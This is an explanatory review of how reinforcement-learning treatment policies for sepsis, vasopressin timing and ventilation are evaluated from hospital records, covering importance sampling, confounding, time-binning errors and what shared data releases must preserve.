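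The policy's score of 84.5 looks too good when converted into deaths. Without discounting, it would mean that just under 8% of patients die. In the test set, 16.4% of patients died in hospital, which would give an undiscounted score of 67. The doctors scored 56.9, which suggests that discounting lowered their score by about 15%. With the same discount, the policy's score would mean almost no deaths.

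Jeter (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, questioned the claims by examining the treatment such a policy would give individual patients. One objection was that a policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors in most runs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that only the healthiest patients count towards the no-drug policy's score. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This is only a partial answer, because patients whose care matches a policy can be unusual in other ways, such as having short stays.

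In their reply, the developers also defended the policy's overlap with practice. They had limited it to treatments that doctors gave fairly often, and in 513 of its 750 patient states more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had. A treatment that one patient in 20 receives carries a weight of 20, and two such treatments in a row carry a combined weight of 400. The developers' simulation of the doctors' policy predicted a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the actual rate of 22.5%. This comparison tests the model well under the doctors' own decisions but provides little evidence about decisions they rarely made.

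The developers were clearly right that the critics' results could not show that the original findings failed to reproduce, because the critics had trained their own model on 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues also described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

By then three of the developers had co-written a warning about such studies. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) ask whether the algorithm had every variable that influenced the doctors, how many patients the evaluation really used, and whether the policy will behave as intended in future. They conclude that learning from records is more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

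### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower decision of when to start vasopressin in adults already receiving norepinephrine. They learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, held back 628 more from the same hospitals, and tested the rule on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours after shock began, the rule indicated whether to start vasopressin, based on 14 measurements that could change hourly and fixed characteristics such as age. It did not cover dosing or when to stop.

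The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a critical-care website, lists the reward.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Patient dies | −20, in the final hour |
| Patient survives the hour | +1 |
| Organ-failure score falls within six hours | +3 |
| Blood lactate falls within six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure recovers to at least 65 mmHg within four hours | +1 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls within four hours | +1 |

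With these numbers, as The Bottom Line points out, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours earns the same survival points as one who dies there after 44 hours. The rule also discounts later rewards by 1% an hour, so a death in hour 120, viewed from the first hour, counts for only about 6 points. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets doctors use less norepinephrine, and the organ-failure score depends partly on the norepinephrine dose. A rule that starts vasopressin early can therefore earn points for the drug's immediate effects whether or not patients live longer.

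In the 227 outside hospitals, the learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The table compares the typical patient when the rule would have started the drug with the typical patient when doctors did.

| Median at the start of vasopressin | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
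| Organ-failure score (0–24) | 9 | 7 |
| Blood lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

### From a higher score to lives saved

OVISS provides direct evidence that the rule scores higher than the doctors and that patients treated as it recommends died less often, but no direct evidence that following it would save lives.

Under weighted importance sampling, the rule scored 31 points higher than the doctors (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 held-out patients in California, it scored 15 points higher, but the interval ran from −48 to 129, so the rule had no clear advantage there. A higher score means fewer deaths only if the reward tracks survival and the patients whose care matched the rule can, once weighted, represent those whose care did not. When the team scored mortality separately, the rule was still ahead by 29 points. This reduces the concern about the reward, but not the concern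 that the matched patients may not represent the others.

To compare mortality, the team classed each hour as matching the rule or not, then compared the odds of death, weighting patients by how unlikely their recorded treatment was, given their condition. Matching the rule was associated with an odds ratio for death of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91). If that ratio applied to whole stays in a group with 40% mortality, mortality would fall to 35%. But the team compared individual hours rather than whole courses of treatment, so a patient who gets vasopressin six hours later than the rule recommends still matches it in every hour before the recommendation.

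This association would translate into lives saved only if the conditions set out earlier hold, including no unmeasured confounding and enough overlap, and the model for the weights is correct. The advantage of matching the rule for an hour must also carry over to following it throughout. Doctors elsewhere would have to accept the advice, give similar doses and keep the rest of their care the same.

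### Agreement over many hours

More histories drop out with every decision, as the earlier sepsis example showed over 13 steps, and hourly decisions make this worse. If a fixed rule and the doctors have an independent 90% chance of agreeing at each step, only about 8% of histories match the rule throughout 24 steps, and about three in a million throughout 120. Keeping half of the histories would require 97% agreement at each step over 24 steps and 99.4% over 120.

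Agreement between the doctor and the rule is not independent from hour to hour. If a patient is stable and neither would act, they go on agreeing for days. More patient histories therefore remain in the analysis than the calculation implies, but these tend to come from patients with an easy course.

In OVISS, the rule recommended vasopressin for 8,884 of the 10,217 outside patients, but doctors gave it to only 3,186, so at least 5,698 patients never received a drug that the rule would have given them. Doctors and the rule both chose vasopressin at some point for 2,362 patients, but started it in the same hour for only 338 (14%). If an evaluation counted only patients treated exactly as recommended, those 338 would have to represent all 8,884, about 26 each. The evaluation could also count up to 1,333 patients for whom the rule never recommended vasopressin, provided doctors never gave it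 to them either.

The effective sample size, which was 0.21% of patients for the stroke policy, shrinks in the same way. Suppose there are two possible actions at each of $T$ steps, the doctors take the recommended one with probability $p$, and the new policy takes it with probability $q$. With independent steps, the effective share of the $N$ patients is roughly

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{N}\approx\left[\frac{q^2}{p}+\frac{(1-q)^2}{1-p}\right]^{-T}$$

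A fixed rule has $q=1$, which gives $p^T$, the 8% above when $p$ is 0.9 and $T$ is 24. If the policy takes the recommended action only 95% of the time, the effective share rises to 52%. Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating such less rigid policies, and note that doctors might prefer to see several reasonable options anyway. But the score then applies to a smaller change, from 90% to 95%, and not to the fixed rule.

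Analysts can also cap the largest weights, as the OVISS team did in its mortality analysis. Capping makes the estimate less variable, but patients with rare treatment histories then represent fewer patients than they should. The Bottom Line asks how many weights the team capped, which would indicate how much bias capping could have added.

### Intervals for treatments that doctors rarely gave

When the records contain too few examples of a treatment, an analyst can report the range of values the policy might have. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) does this for ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from the database behind the AI Clinician. The simulator has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, but only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations, about one in eight, appear more than 20 times in the records. For the rest, the simulator needs an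 invented outcome.

ICU-Sepsis by default gives a rare treatment the average effect of the common treatments in the same state. Another setting makes rare treatments fatal. With the default, a policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 78.0%, almost the same as the doctors' 78.2%. With the other setting, the random policy's survival rate falls to 0.8% and the doctors' to 41.6%.

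Death is the worst possible outcome, so the second figure is a lower limit whatever the rare treatments really do. The highest possible value comes from assuming that they always save the patient. If $J_{\text{death}}$ is the lower limit and $p_\pi$ is the chance that policy $\pi$ uses at least one rare treatment during a stay, then

$$J_{\text{death}}(\pi)\le J(\pi)\le J_{\text{death}}(\pi)+p_\pi$$

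For the doctors, $p_\pi$ is 47.6%, so their survival rate in the simulator could be from 41.6% to 89.2%. The best policy that avoids rare treatments has a single simulated survival rate of 87.5%, so it isn't certain to beat the doctors, although it looks nine points better under the default setting. The doctors' real survival rate is known, but their simulated rate is uncertain because the simulator discards what happened after treatments with 20 or fewer examples.

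A milder assumption is that rare treatments have no hidden benefit, meaning they are no better than the average of the common ones. This lowers the doctors' upper limit to 78.2%, so the restricted policy ranks higher. Among comparisons where at least one policy used rare treatments, Alif and colleagues could settle 46.3% with this assumption and 6.6% without it. Allowing even a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit cut the 46.3% to 24.9%.

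The team tested the method in a sepsis simulator whose workings it knew exactly. None of the 152,237 settled comparisons was wrong, but about one in ten was wrong when the team had to estimate the effects of common treatments from records. The intervals also assume that those recorded effects are causal, so they do not protect against confounding.

This matters for OVISS because its learning method, fitted Q-iteration, can choose an action that nobody took in a given state. The Bottom Line notes that the team did not penalize such choices. An interval would show how much of the rule's 31-point lead depends on them.

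### Checks for hidden factors

The OVISS team reported an E-value of 1.46, meaning that a hidden factor associated with both matching the rule and death, by a risk ratio of 1.46 each, could explain the whole result. Unlike the stroke study's 18.37, this figure comes from a standard conversion. For a common outcome, VanderWeele and Ding approximate the risk ratio by taking the square root of the odds ratio, which turns 0.81 into 0.9. The same method gives an E-value of about 1.27 for 0.91, the end of the confidence interval closer to no effect.

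Those requirements are modest. The records left out the source of the infection and how soon doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. They also lacked heart ultrasound findings and signs such as how quickly colour returns to a pressed fingertip, which The Bottom Line says doctors may use to decide whether to start vasopressin. One of these factors, or several together, could plausibly reach 1.27 even after adjustment for the recorded measurements.

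The team also ran two negative controls, which are comparisons that should show no effect if the analysis is sound. The first tested whether matching the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, and found no clear association (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). But frail patients are no more likely to die in odd hours than in even ones, so this check would show no association even if frailty had distorted the main result. The second control was more useful. It replaced the learned rule with an arbitrary one that starts vasopressin two hours after shock begins. The odds ratio for death with matching that rule was 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30), which is some evidence that matching just any early-treatment rule does not produce a favourable result.

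The findings were similar among patients who received vasopressin after the rule had recommended it, and neutral among those for whom the rule never recommended it. Adding hospital and intensive-care-unit characteristics gave an odds ratio of 0.87 in the Pittsburgh data, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01. The authors call this consistent with the main finding. The direction of the effect does agree, but the interval now includes 1, which corresponds to no effect.

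Changes to the learning set-up weakened the result more. With a discount of 5% an hour instead of 1%, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The advantage was also no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. These changes are all plausible, and a result that depends on one particular reward and time step is weak support for a treatment rule.

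Patients whose treatment matched the rule also had about half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47, 0.46 to 0.49). Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had found little improvement in kidney function, according to The Bottom Line. Those trials did not test this rule, so they do not directly contradict the result, but an effect this large is reason to suspect that the groups differed in ways the records missed.

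A smaller study found a similar advantage when treatment followed a more cautious rule. De Nadal examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol withheld vasopressin until norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. Following the OVISS rule would often break that protocol, since half its recommendations came at norepinephrine doses of 0.20 or below. Yet 30.6% of patients treated according to the protocol died, compared with 52.6% of the others, and the difference persisted after adjustment.

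The make-up of the groups may explain this. De Nadal's figures imply that 63 of the 98 patients treated according to the protocol never reached the threshold and never received vasopressin, which means that many had milder shock. Only 19 patients in the study started the drug early. De Nadal warns that confounding and time-related bias remain possible. If two conflicting rules can both be associated with better survival when treatment agrees with them, that agreement alone is poor evidence for either rule.

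### Moving to other hospitals

Gottesman and colleagues warn that a policy may fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if standards of care shift. OVISS covered many hospitals, which is a strength, but nobody there treated a patient with the rule. The team repeated a retrospective comparison on new records, and if doctors everywhere respond to the same unrecorded signs, the same confounding will appear at every hospital.

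The hospitals also differed in when they started vasopressin. Doctors in the California data typically started it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14 µg/kg/min, while those in Pittsburgh waited until 0.6. The rule recommended starting at a median of 0.20 in Pittsburgh, far below local practice. Hospitals that depart this much from the rule would test it hardest, but they have fewer patients whose treatment matched it. One dataset had 910 patients from 208 hospitals, about four per hospital, too few to tell whether the rule would suit any one of them.

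Some differences may come from the records rather than the patients. In OVISS, 9% of the Boston patients were on a ventilator at some point, compared with 75% in Pittsburgh. But 55% of the AI Clinician's patients, from the same Boston hospital, had needed one within three days. The low figure in OVISS probably reflects how the team extracted the data, which matters because ventilation was one of the rule's inputs. In a related problem, the AI Clinician's developers had to exclude many hospitals that did not record changes in infusion pump rates. Those hospitals also could not give the policy the information it needs at the bedside.

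The same questions apply to an October 2026 study of VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings. Its developers in Seoul and the United States trained it on recorded care and intensive-care doctors' preferences. Among 283 patients in Seoul, those whose care was closer to the recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days (days alive without a ventilator). Among 1,011 patients at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, the difference was 3.1 days. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, discusses these results in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026).

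Both figures are associations, like the 0.81 in OVISS. Bihorac suggests that agreement with the system may be more common for patients who are easier to manage, and they would probably leave the ventilator sooner whatever the system recommended. VentPilot also scored higher under fitted Q-evaluation, but that score is in units of its reward, so it does not confirm the extra days. The smaller difference at the Mayo Clinic might mean that the policy transfers imperfectly, or it might be chance, since the Seoul group was small.

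### What randomised trials have tested

Trials of vasopressin long before OVISS compared it with norepinephrine rather than testing when to start it. In VASST, published in 2008, researchers randomly assigned 778 patients to low-dose vasopressin or more norepinephrine, according to NEJM Clinician. Neither VASST nor VANISH, a later trial of the same two drugs, showed a significant reduction in deaths. OVISS cites a hint in VASST that patients with less severe shock benefited more, which would be consistent with a benefit from earlier treatment, but the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.10). When OVISS was published, no completed trial had established the best time to start vasopressin.

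The VASSPR trial tests when to add vasopressin. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* describes a plan to enrol 2,050 patients and advise one group of doctors to add vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min and the other when it reaches 0.4. The trial randomises clusters rather than individual patients and later switches each cluster to the other advice. Doctors remain free to depart from the advice. The trial began in February 2024, a year before OVISS appeared, and is due to finish in July 2026, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*. A 300-patient pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, listed in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*, uses alerts to prompt doctors at a lower or higher norepinephrine dose.

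Both trials test a simple explanation for the learned rule's apparent success, that doctors start vasopressin too late, but neither tests the rule itself. VASSPR's two thresholds lie on either side of the typical doses at which the OVISS rule and the doctors started. If moving the threshold that far does not change mortality, any benefit from the rule would have to come mainly from choosing the right moment for each patient. *Septischer Schock*, published in the German medical journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt on 19 November 2026, reported that earlier use of vasopressin does not reduce mortality. This makes a general advantage for early treatment less likely but does not rule out a benefit from individual timing.

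No trial of the OVISS rule itself appears to have been registered by early December 2026. The OVISS study calls for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. Lesnick, in a summary for clinicians, found the study interesting but not a reason to change practice. The Bottom Line concludes that the study supports a survival benefit, which is more than the evidence allows. However, it gives sound practical advice to update the learning method first, then test it on real patients with a person checking that its decisions are not dangerous.

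## Sepsis records: errors in the timing of data

To learn from a doctor's decision, a program needs data on what the doctor knew at the time. Hospitals record data at irregular times, as nurses chart blood pressure, laboratories return results and doctors change doses. Researchers usually turn these records into a regular sequence by dividing each stay into blocks of equal length, which they call temporal resampling or binning. This can put the result of a treatment into the patient state that is supposed to precede the treatment, an error known as temporal misalignment.

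*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) describes a typical procedure. Sun and Tang follow each patient from up to 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to up to 52 hours after it and divide that period into blocks. For each block, they summarise 33 measurements that change over time, such as heart rate, and define the action as the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose given. Most sepsis studies use four-hour blocks, which Sun and Tang trace to the AI Clinician.

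Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 had resampled their data into time blocks. The blocks ranged from ten minutes to six months, and 16 studies used four-hour blocks throughout. Of the seven studies that did not resample, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as if they were evenly spaced, and only one modelled the actual timing.

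### Three events in one block

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 mmHg at 09:00, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 10:00, and the pressure is 75 at 11:00. All three fall in the block from 08:00 to 12:00, which records an average pressure of 65 and that the patient received the drug.

The program learns from this block as if a doctor had given a vasopressor to a patient whose pressure was 65, the level that OVISS counted as recovery. The average hides the reading of 55 that prompted the treatment, and it already includes half of the drug's effect. If the pressure stays at 75 in the next block, the drug appears to have raised it by 10 points instead of 20. Storing the last reading instead would be worse, because the state would then be 75 and would already include the drug's whole effect.

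Frost and colleagues credit Tang, Yao and colleagues' study of sepsis treatment, *Off by a beat* (2026), with showing the danger of summarising measurements and treatments over the same block of time. Any measurement taken after the treatment began may reflect the treatment, so the program is using information that was not available when the treatment was chosen.

The error does more damage when a drug works in some patients and not in others. Take 400 hypothetical patients. At 09:00, 200 of them have a pressure of 55, and doctors toss a coin to decide which half to treat, so there is no confounding. The drug raises the pressure to 75 in 80 of the 100 treated patients, of whom 16 die. It does nothing for the other 20, of whom 12 die. The untreated patients stay at 55, and 40 of them die. The drug therefore cuts the death rate from 40% to 28%. The remaining 200 patients have a steady pressure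 of 65 and get no drug, and 10 of them die. After averaging, the records look like this:

| Average pressure in the block | Drug | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Given | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 55 | Not given | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 65 | Given | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| 65 | Not given | 200 | 10 | 5% |

The drug now looks harmful at both pressures, so a program that learns from these records will give it to no one. The treated patients recorded at 55 are only those in whom the drug failed. The patients it helped are recorded at 65, where the program compares them with people who were never in danger.

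### Why the test data hide the error

Researchers would normally score this policy on patients held back from training. If they process those patients' records in the same way, the test data will have the same four rows. Importance sampling then estimates that 62 patients would die under the learned policy, 40% of the 120 at 55 and 5% of the 280 at 65. Under the doctors, 78 patients died, so the learned policy appears to save 16 lives.

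Once deployed, the policy would receive a pressure reading of 55 at 10:00, before any treatment, and withhold the drug. Of the 200 patients with low pressure, 80 would die, along with 10 of the others. That total of 90 deaths is 12 more than under the doctors' decisions. Treating everyone whose pressure was 55 would have reduced deaths to 66.

The importance weights average 1 here, so the check from the first section does not detect the error. A larger test set would not help, nor would records from another hospital if the same code processed them. Correctly timed records of these patients would have given the right answer, because the doctors' choices were random and the original readings were available. The researchers introduced the distortion when they processed the records, so they can remove it.

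Schulam and Saria (2018) showed in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* that averaging measurements over time can reverse the apparent effect of an action. They simulated a system in which actions were more likely after low readings, then fitted models to readings averaged over blocks of different lengths. When the blocks were longest (20 and 25 time steps) and the link between readings and actions was strong, the models learned the opposite of the action's true effect. A model that used the exact times recovered the true effect.

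The simulation kept the actions in full detail and averaged only the readings, so losing detail in the readings was enough to cause the error. Schulam and Saria call this a form of confounding, because the decision-maker responded to particular values that were lost in the averaging. All the models were accurate when actions did not depend on the readings, but doctors' decisions nearly always depend on readings.

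### Moving the treatment to the next block

The usual correction pairs the measurements from one block with the treatment in the following block. If $t_k$ is the start of block $k$, Sun and Tang build the state from everything recorded up to $t_{k+1}$ and take the action from the interval between $t_{k+1}$ and $t_{k+2}$. The program then uses only measurements taken before the treatment.

In the example, however, this pairs the drug given at 10:00 with measurements from 04:00 to 08:00, when the patient's pressure may have been a healthy 70. The next state, the average for 08:00 to 12:00, is 65. The program learns that a doctor gave a vasopressor to a patient who did not need one and that the pressure then fell, so the low reading that caused the treatment appears to be its result.

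Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens, using the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin. They looked for high glucose readings followed by an increase in insulin and low readings followed by a decrease. Even with one-hour blocks and the corrected alignment, over 70% of these pairs fell within a single block and so appeared in the wrong order. The proportion rose as the blocks got longer.

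The figure is high because doctors often respond in much less time than a block lasts. If a reading is equally likely to fall anywhere in a block of $w$ minutes and a doctor responds $d$ minutes later, the chance that both fall in the same block is $1-d/w$. Doctors typically increased insulin 14 minutes after a high reading, which gives 77% for one-hour blocks and 94% for four-hour blocks. The correction works best when doctors respond slowly relative to the length of a block, but in intensive care they often respond within minutes.

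Frost and colleagues prefer to keep the actual times. In a semi-Markov decision process, each real decision is one step, and the program also learns how long it was until the next decision. The learning target becomes

$$y=r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s')$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between decisions, $r$ is the discounted reward collected during that time and $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the state at the next decision. For the patient in the example, the state at 10:00 would contain the reading of 55 and the fact that it was an hour old. The reading of 75 would appear only in a later state.

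### A trial with virtual patients

Frost and colleagues used two simulators to test whether resampling leads to worse treatment, since they needed to run the learned policies and observe the results. LavaGap is a simple game in which a program that sees only part of a grid must cross it to reach a goal without falling into lava. The UVA/Padova simulator models blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, and the US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a substitute for animal studies of insulin systems. The version they used had 30 virtual patients, with 18 for training and six each for validation and testing.

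The team changed the diabetes simulator so that the time between insulin decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. They trained a policy by trial and error inside the simulator and stopped when it reached 70–80% of its best performance. This stood in for a competent doctor who could still improve. Its decisions supplied ten million steps of records, which the team prepared in four ways:

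- The unprocessed version kept the real intervals between decisions.
- The interpolated version treated every ten minutes as a new decision, so a dose held for an hour became six decisions.
- The two binned versions averaged measurements and doses over two-hour or four-hour blocks, using the corrected alignment.

The team then used three learning methods to train policies on each version, with 50 runs for each combination. One method only imitated the recorded decisions, while the other two, implicit and conservative Q-learning, were designed to improve on them. The team ran every resulting policy on the six test patients.

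Both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated doctor when they learned from unprocessed records. With four-hour blocks, all three methods did worse than the simulated doctor, scoring up to 60% lower than with unprocessed records. Two-hour blocks gave results between those for interpolated data and four-hour blocks. Only unprocessed records consistently improved both the time patients spent at a healthy glucose level and how often simulations ended early because glucose became dangerously high or low. The results in LavaGap were very similar.

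Fitted Q-evaluation failed to detect the harm. For policies trained on binned records, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. It estimated the effects of actions from the same binned records used to train the policies, so its estimates included the same false benefits. The error remained when the team applied it to the starting states of patients outside the training data. With unprocessed records, its predictions were reasonably accurate.

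The 60% figure should not be applied to hospitals. The simulated doctor never waited more than two hours between decisions, so every four-hour block merged at least two of them. A stable patient in a real unit may go much longer without a change in treatment. The simulated decision times were also unrelated to the patient's condition, and the authors acknowledge that their simple simulators may be unusually sensitive to lost detail.

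The team also never tested the binned policies at the two- or four-hour intervals they had learned from. One test used irregular intervals and the other required a decision every ten minutes. Part of the fall may therefore come from using a policy at the wrong pace. A hospital could avoid that by consulting the policy only every four hours, but this would not restore the order of events in the training records. The trial gives strong evidence that resampling can produce harmful policies with excellent scores, but it does not show how much of the harm comes from each cause.

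### Comparing steps of one, two, four and eight hours

Shorter blocks seem the obvious compromise. Sun and Tang compared four block lengths on 18,377 real intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, using the corrected alignment throughout. They adjusted the dose levels to the block length and used the same patients for every comparison. They scored each policy on test records prepared with all four lengths, so that every policy faced the same test.

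A policy earned 100 points if the patient survived and none otherwise. The evaluation did not discount these points, so the scores can be read as estimated survival percentages. The doctors scored 94.1. The table gives the results for the more stable of two versions of the learning method.

| Block length in test records | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
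| 1 hour | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| 2 hours | 93.5 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 91.8 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| 8 hours | 94.1 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.1 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the best and most stable overall. Only the two-hour policy never scored below the doctors, but the differences are small and most of the confidence intervals overlap. The highest score, 97.6, has an effective sample size of only 26 patients. With the other version of the method, the ranking changed and no block length was consistently best.

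Shorter blocks also leave fewer patients to base the score on, as with the hourly decisions in OVISS. With one-hour test records, the effective sample size for the one-hour policy was 48, under 2% of the roughly 2,760 test patients. With eight-hour records it was 341, or about 12%.

These small differences do not contradict the large fall in the simulated trial. Sun and Tang had only retrospective scores, which were unreliable for binned records in the trial. Their comparison shows that block length affects the policy and its score, but not which length would save the most patients.

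The right length for a time block probably depends on the treatment. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) used 24-hour blocks for steroid treatment to make the records more complete and easier to compare. The paper acknowledges that blocks this long may miss rapid falls in blood pressure and short-lived side effects. Day-long blocks are easier to defend for steroids than for vasopressors because steroid courses usually last for days. However, if the data are misaligned, the state could still include the effects of a dose given that morning.

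### Times for orders, doses and measurements

Keeping the original times helps only if they are correct. A hospital may record separate times for when a doctor ordered a drug, when a nurse charted it and when the infusion pump delivered it. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* (2019) describes a project that combined all three. The project team treated the pump's data as the truth about what the patient received, which let them separate real dosing errors from charting errors. They found it difficult to align the times.

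Electronic records can differ greatly from what happens at the bedside. *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* (2026) compared bedside recordings of 11 continuously infused drugs with two tables in the electronic record, one of orders and one of administered doses. On average, only 31% of a patient's bedside recordings matched the orders, and the same percentage matched the administered doses. Of the 199 errors in the table of administered doses, 175 were missing entries. For vasopressin, the typical error rate was 17% in the orders but 100% in the administered doses, so a study of when to start vasopressin could reach different conclusions depending on which table it used.

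Charted times were more accurate on two general wards, where *Model-informed precision dosing of vancomycin in clinical practice* (2024) found that 128 of 143 doses had a charted time within 15 minutes of the observed one, though a few errors were as long as 67 minutes. An error of 15 minutes could reverse the recorded order of a glucose reading and an insulin change that were 14 minutes apart, though it matters little for many other purposes. *Mind the Gap* (Raimann, König and colleagues, 2024) found that staff in German intensive-care units left many single injections of sedatives, painkillers and blood-pressure drugs out of the digital record. If nobody records an injection that raises a patient's blood pressure, a program will attribute the rise to something else.

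Random charting errors make a drug look less effective. Suppose doctors assign a drug by coin toss and it cuts deaths from 30% to 25%, but one in five chart entries is wrong about whether the patient received it. The charted death rates are then 29% and 26%, so the apparent benefit falls from five percentage points to three. Errors that depend on how ill the patient is can make the drug look either better or worse than it is.

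*Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) proposes a correction for cases where nobody knows the true treatment. The chart entry, the reward and the patient's next state all carry information about what the patient received. If the three are independent given the patient's current state and true treatment, and the chart is more accurate than a guess, the analyst can work out how often the chart is wrong and estimate the policy's value. The independence assumption fails if, for example, a nurse forgets to chart a dose because the patient collapsed soon after it. Recording delivery directly from the pump makes this assumption unnecessary.

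The case for accurate measurement times is the strongest, because simulations with a known right answer show that losing them can produce a harmful policy. The case for separate order and delivery times rests on good evidence that the records disagree and a sound argument that this biases the score. The bedside studies did not measure how much this harms a learned policy.

### Missing values, code and responsibility

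An empty cell in a chart may mean nobody took the measurement, nobody wrote it down or the software lost it. Researchers often fill such gaps with the previous value, which makes an old reading look like a new one. Filling them with a later value would reintroduce the look-ahead error. Researchers may also read an empty drug entry as "not given", which would often have been wrong in the paediatric unit. An analyst could check these choices if researchers marked each gap, with its reason if known, and recorded the age of the last reading.

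Researchers also need to keep each version of the code that turns raw records into blocks. Reviews disagree about what some studies did. Sun and Tang list one-hour steps for a 2025 sepsis study by Tu and colleagues, while Frost and colleagues list four-hour steps. The exact code could settle this disagreement and the previous section's conflicting figures for ventilation at the same Boston hospital. Code that many teams reuse can also spread a timing error from one study to the next.

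Frost and colleagues completed REFORMS for their trial, a checklist on which machine-learning researchers report the exact version of their code, the percentage of missing data and every change made between the raw records and the model. The checklist is a set of consensus recommendations, and the trial did not test whether following them leads to better policies. Following them would, however, let another team discover that a state contained measurements taken after the treatment, which the team could not detect from a score. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that no amount of extra data can replace a necessary distinction lost before release, so the original records also need to be kept.

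The recommendation to name an owner for the records also lacks direct evidence, but there is a practical argument for it. If a hospital replaces its pumps or changes when nurses chart a dose, a policy trained on the old timing will receive states that mean something different. Somebody has to know that the policy depends on the recorded dose times, check them after each change and have the authority to suspend the policy until they are right.

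## Shared health records: what a data release must keep

The timing errors in the sepsis records arose after researchers had received the data. But hospitals often alter records before sharing them, to make patients harder to identify. They delete names, reduce exact dates to the year, group ages into bands and sometimes drop unusual patients. Evaluating a learned policy may require some of the lost detail, because the data must contain anything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

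The details that identify a patient are sometimes different from those an evaluation needs. For example, a date of birth can identify a patient but may add little to an evaluation that already has the patient's age, while a blood pressure reading may be essential to the evaluation without helping anyone find the patient. Lee and colleagues work out which distinctions between patients a given evaluation needs.

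### Which patients can share a record

Suppose a hospital holds each patient's full history $h$ but releases only a reduced version, such as an age band and sex. Patients with different histories can then have identical released records. An outside analyst sees the reduced record, the treatment and the outcome, and wants to know the value of a new policy. Lee and colleagues assume that the full history contains every confounder, that doctors sometimes gave each treatment the new policy might choose, and that the analyst knows how likely doctors were to give each treatment to a patient with history $h$.

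The answer depends on the importance weights from the first section. Here $w(h,a)$ is the weight of a patient with history $h$ who receives treatment $a$.

The release supports the evaluation exactly when, for each treatment, all the histories behind the same released record have the same weight. The analyst can then multiply each outcome by its weight and take the average, as with the full records. If histories with different weights share a record, two populations can produce identical released data even though the policy has a different value in each. Releasing more patients' records does not help, because both populations would still produce the same data.

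A hospital can therefore leave a great deal out of the release. Two patients with quite different illnesses can have identical records if doctors were equally likely to treat them and the new policy would be too.

What the hospital has to keep depends on the question the data must answer. In the earlier drug example, deleting severity leaves the estimated death rate under the doctors' own policy at 275 per 1,000, because all the weights are 1 when that policy is the one being evaluated. A release can also be enough to compare two policies even if it is not enough to estimate the death rate under either one. Suppose a release merges severe and mild cases only among patients over 80, and two policies treat those patients identically. Those patients' death rate is unknown but the same under both policies, so it cancels out of the difference.

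### The drug example without severity

In the example, doctors treated 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, so under "treat everyone" each treated severe patient has a weight of 1.25 and each treated mild patient a weight of 5. If the hospital deletes severity, the records no longer distinguish the two groups and the condition fails.

Lee and colleagues also prove how much damage this can do. For outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest possible width of the range of answers is

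$$\Omega=\min_{c}\,\max_{h}\,\sum_a \pi_b(a\mid h)\,\lvert w(h,a)-c_a\rvert$$

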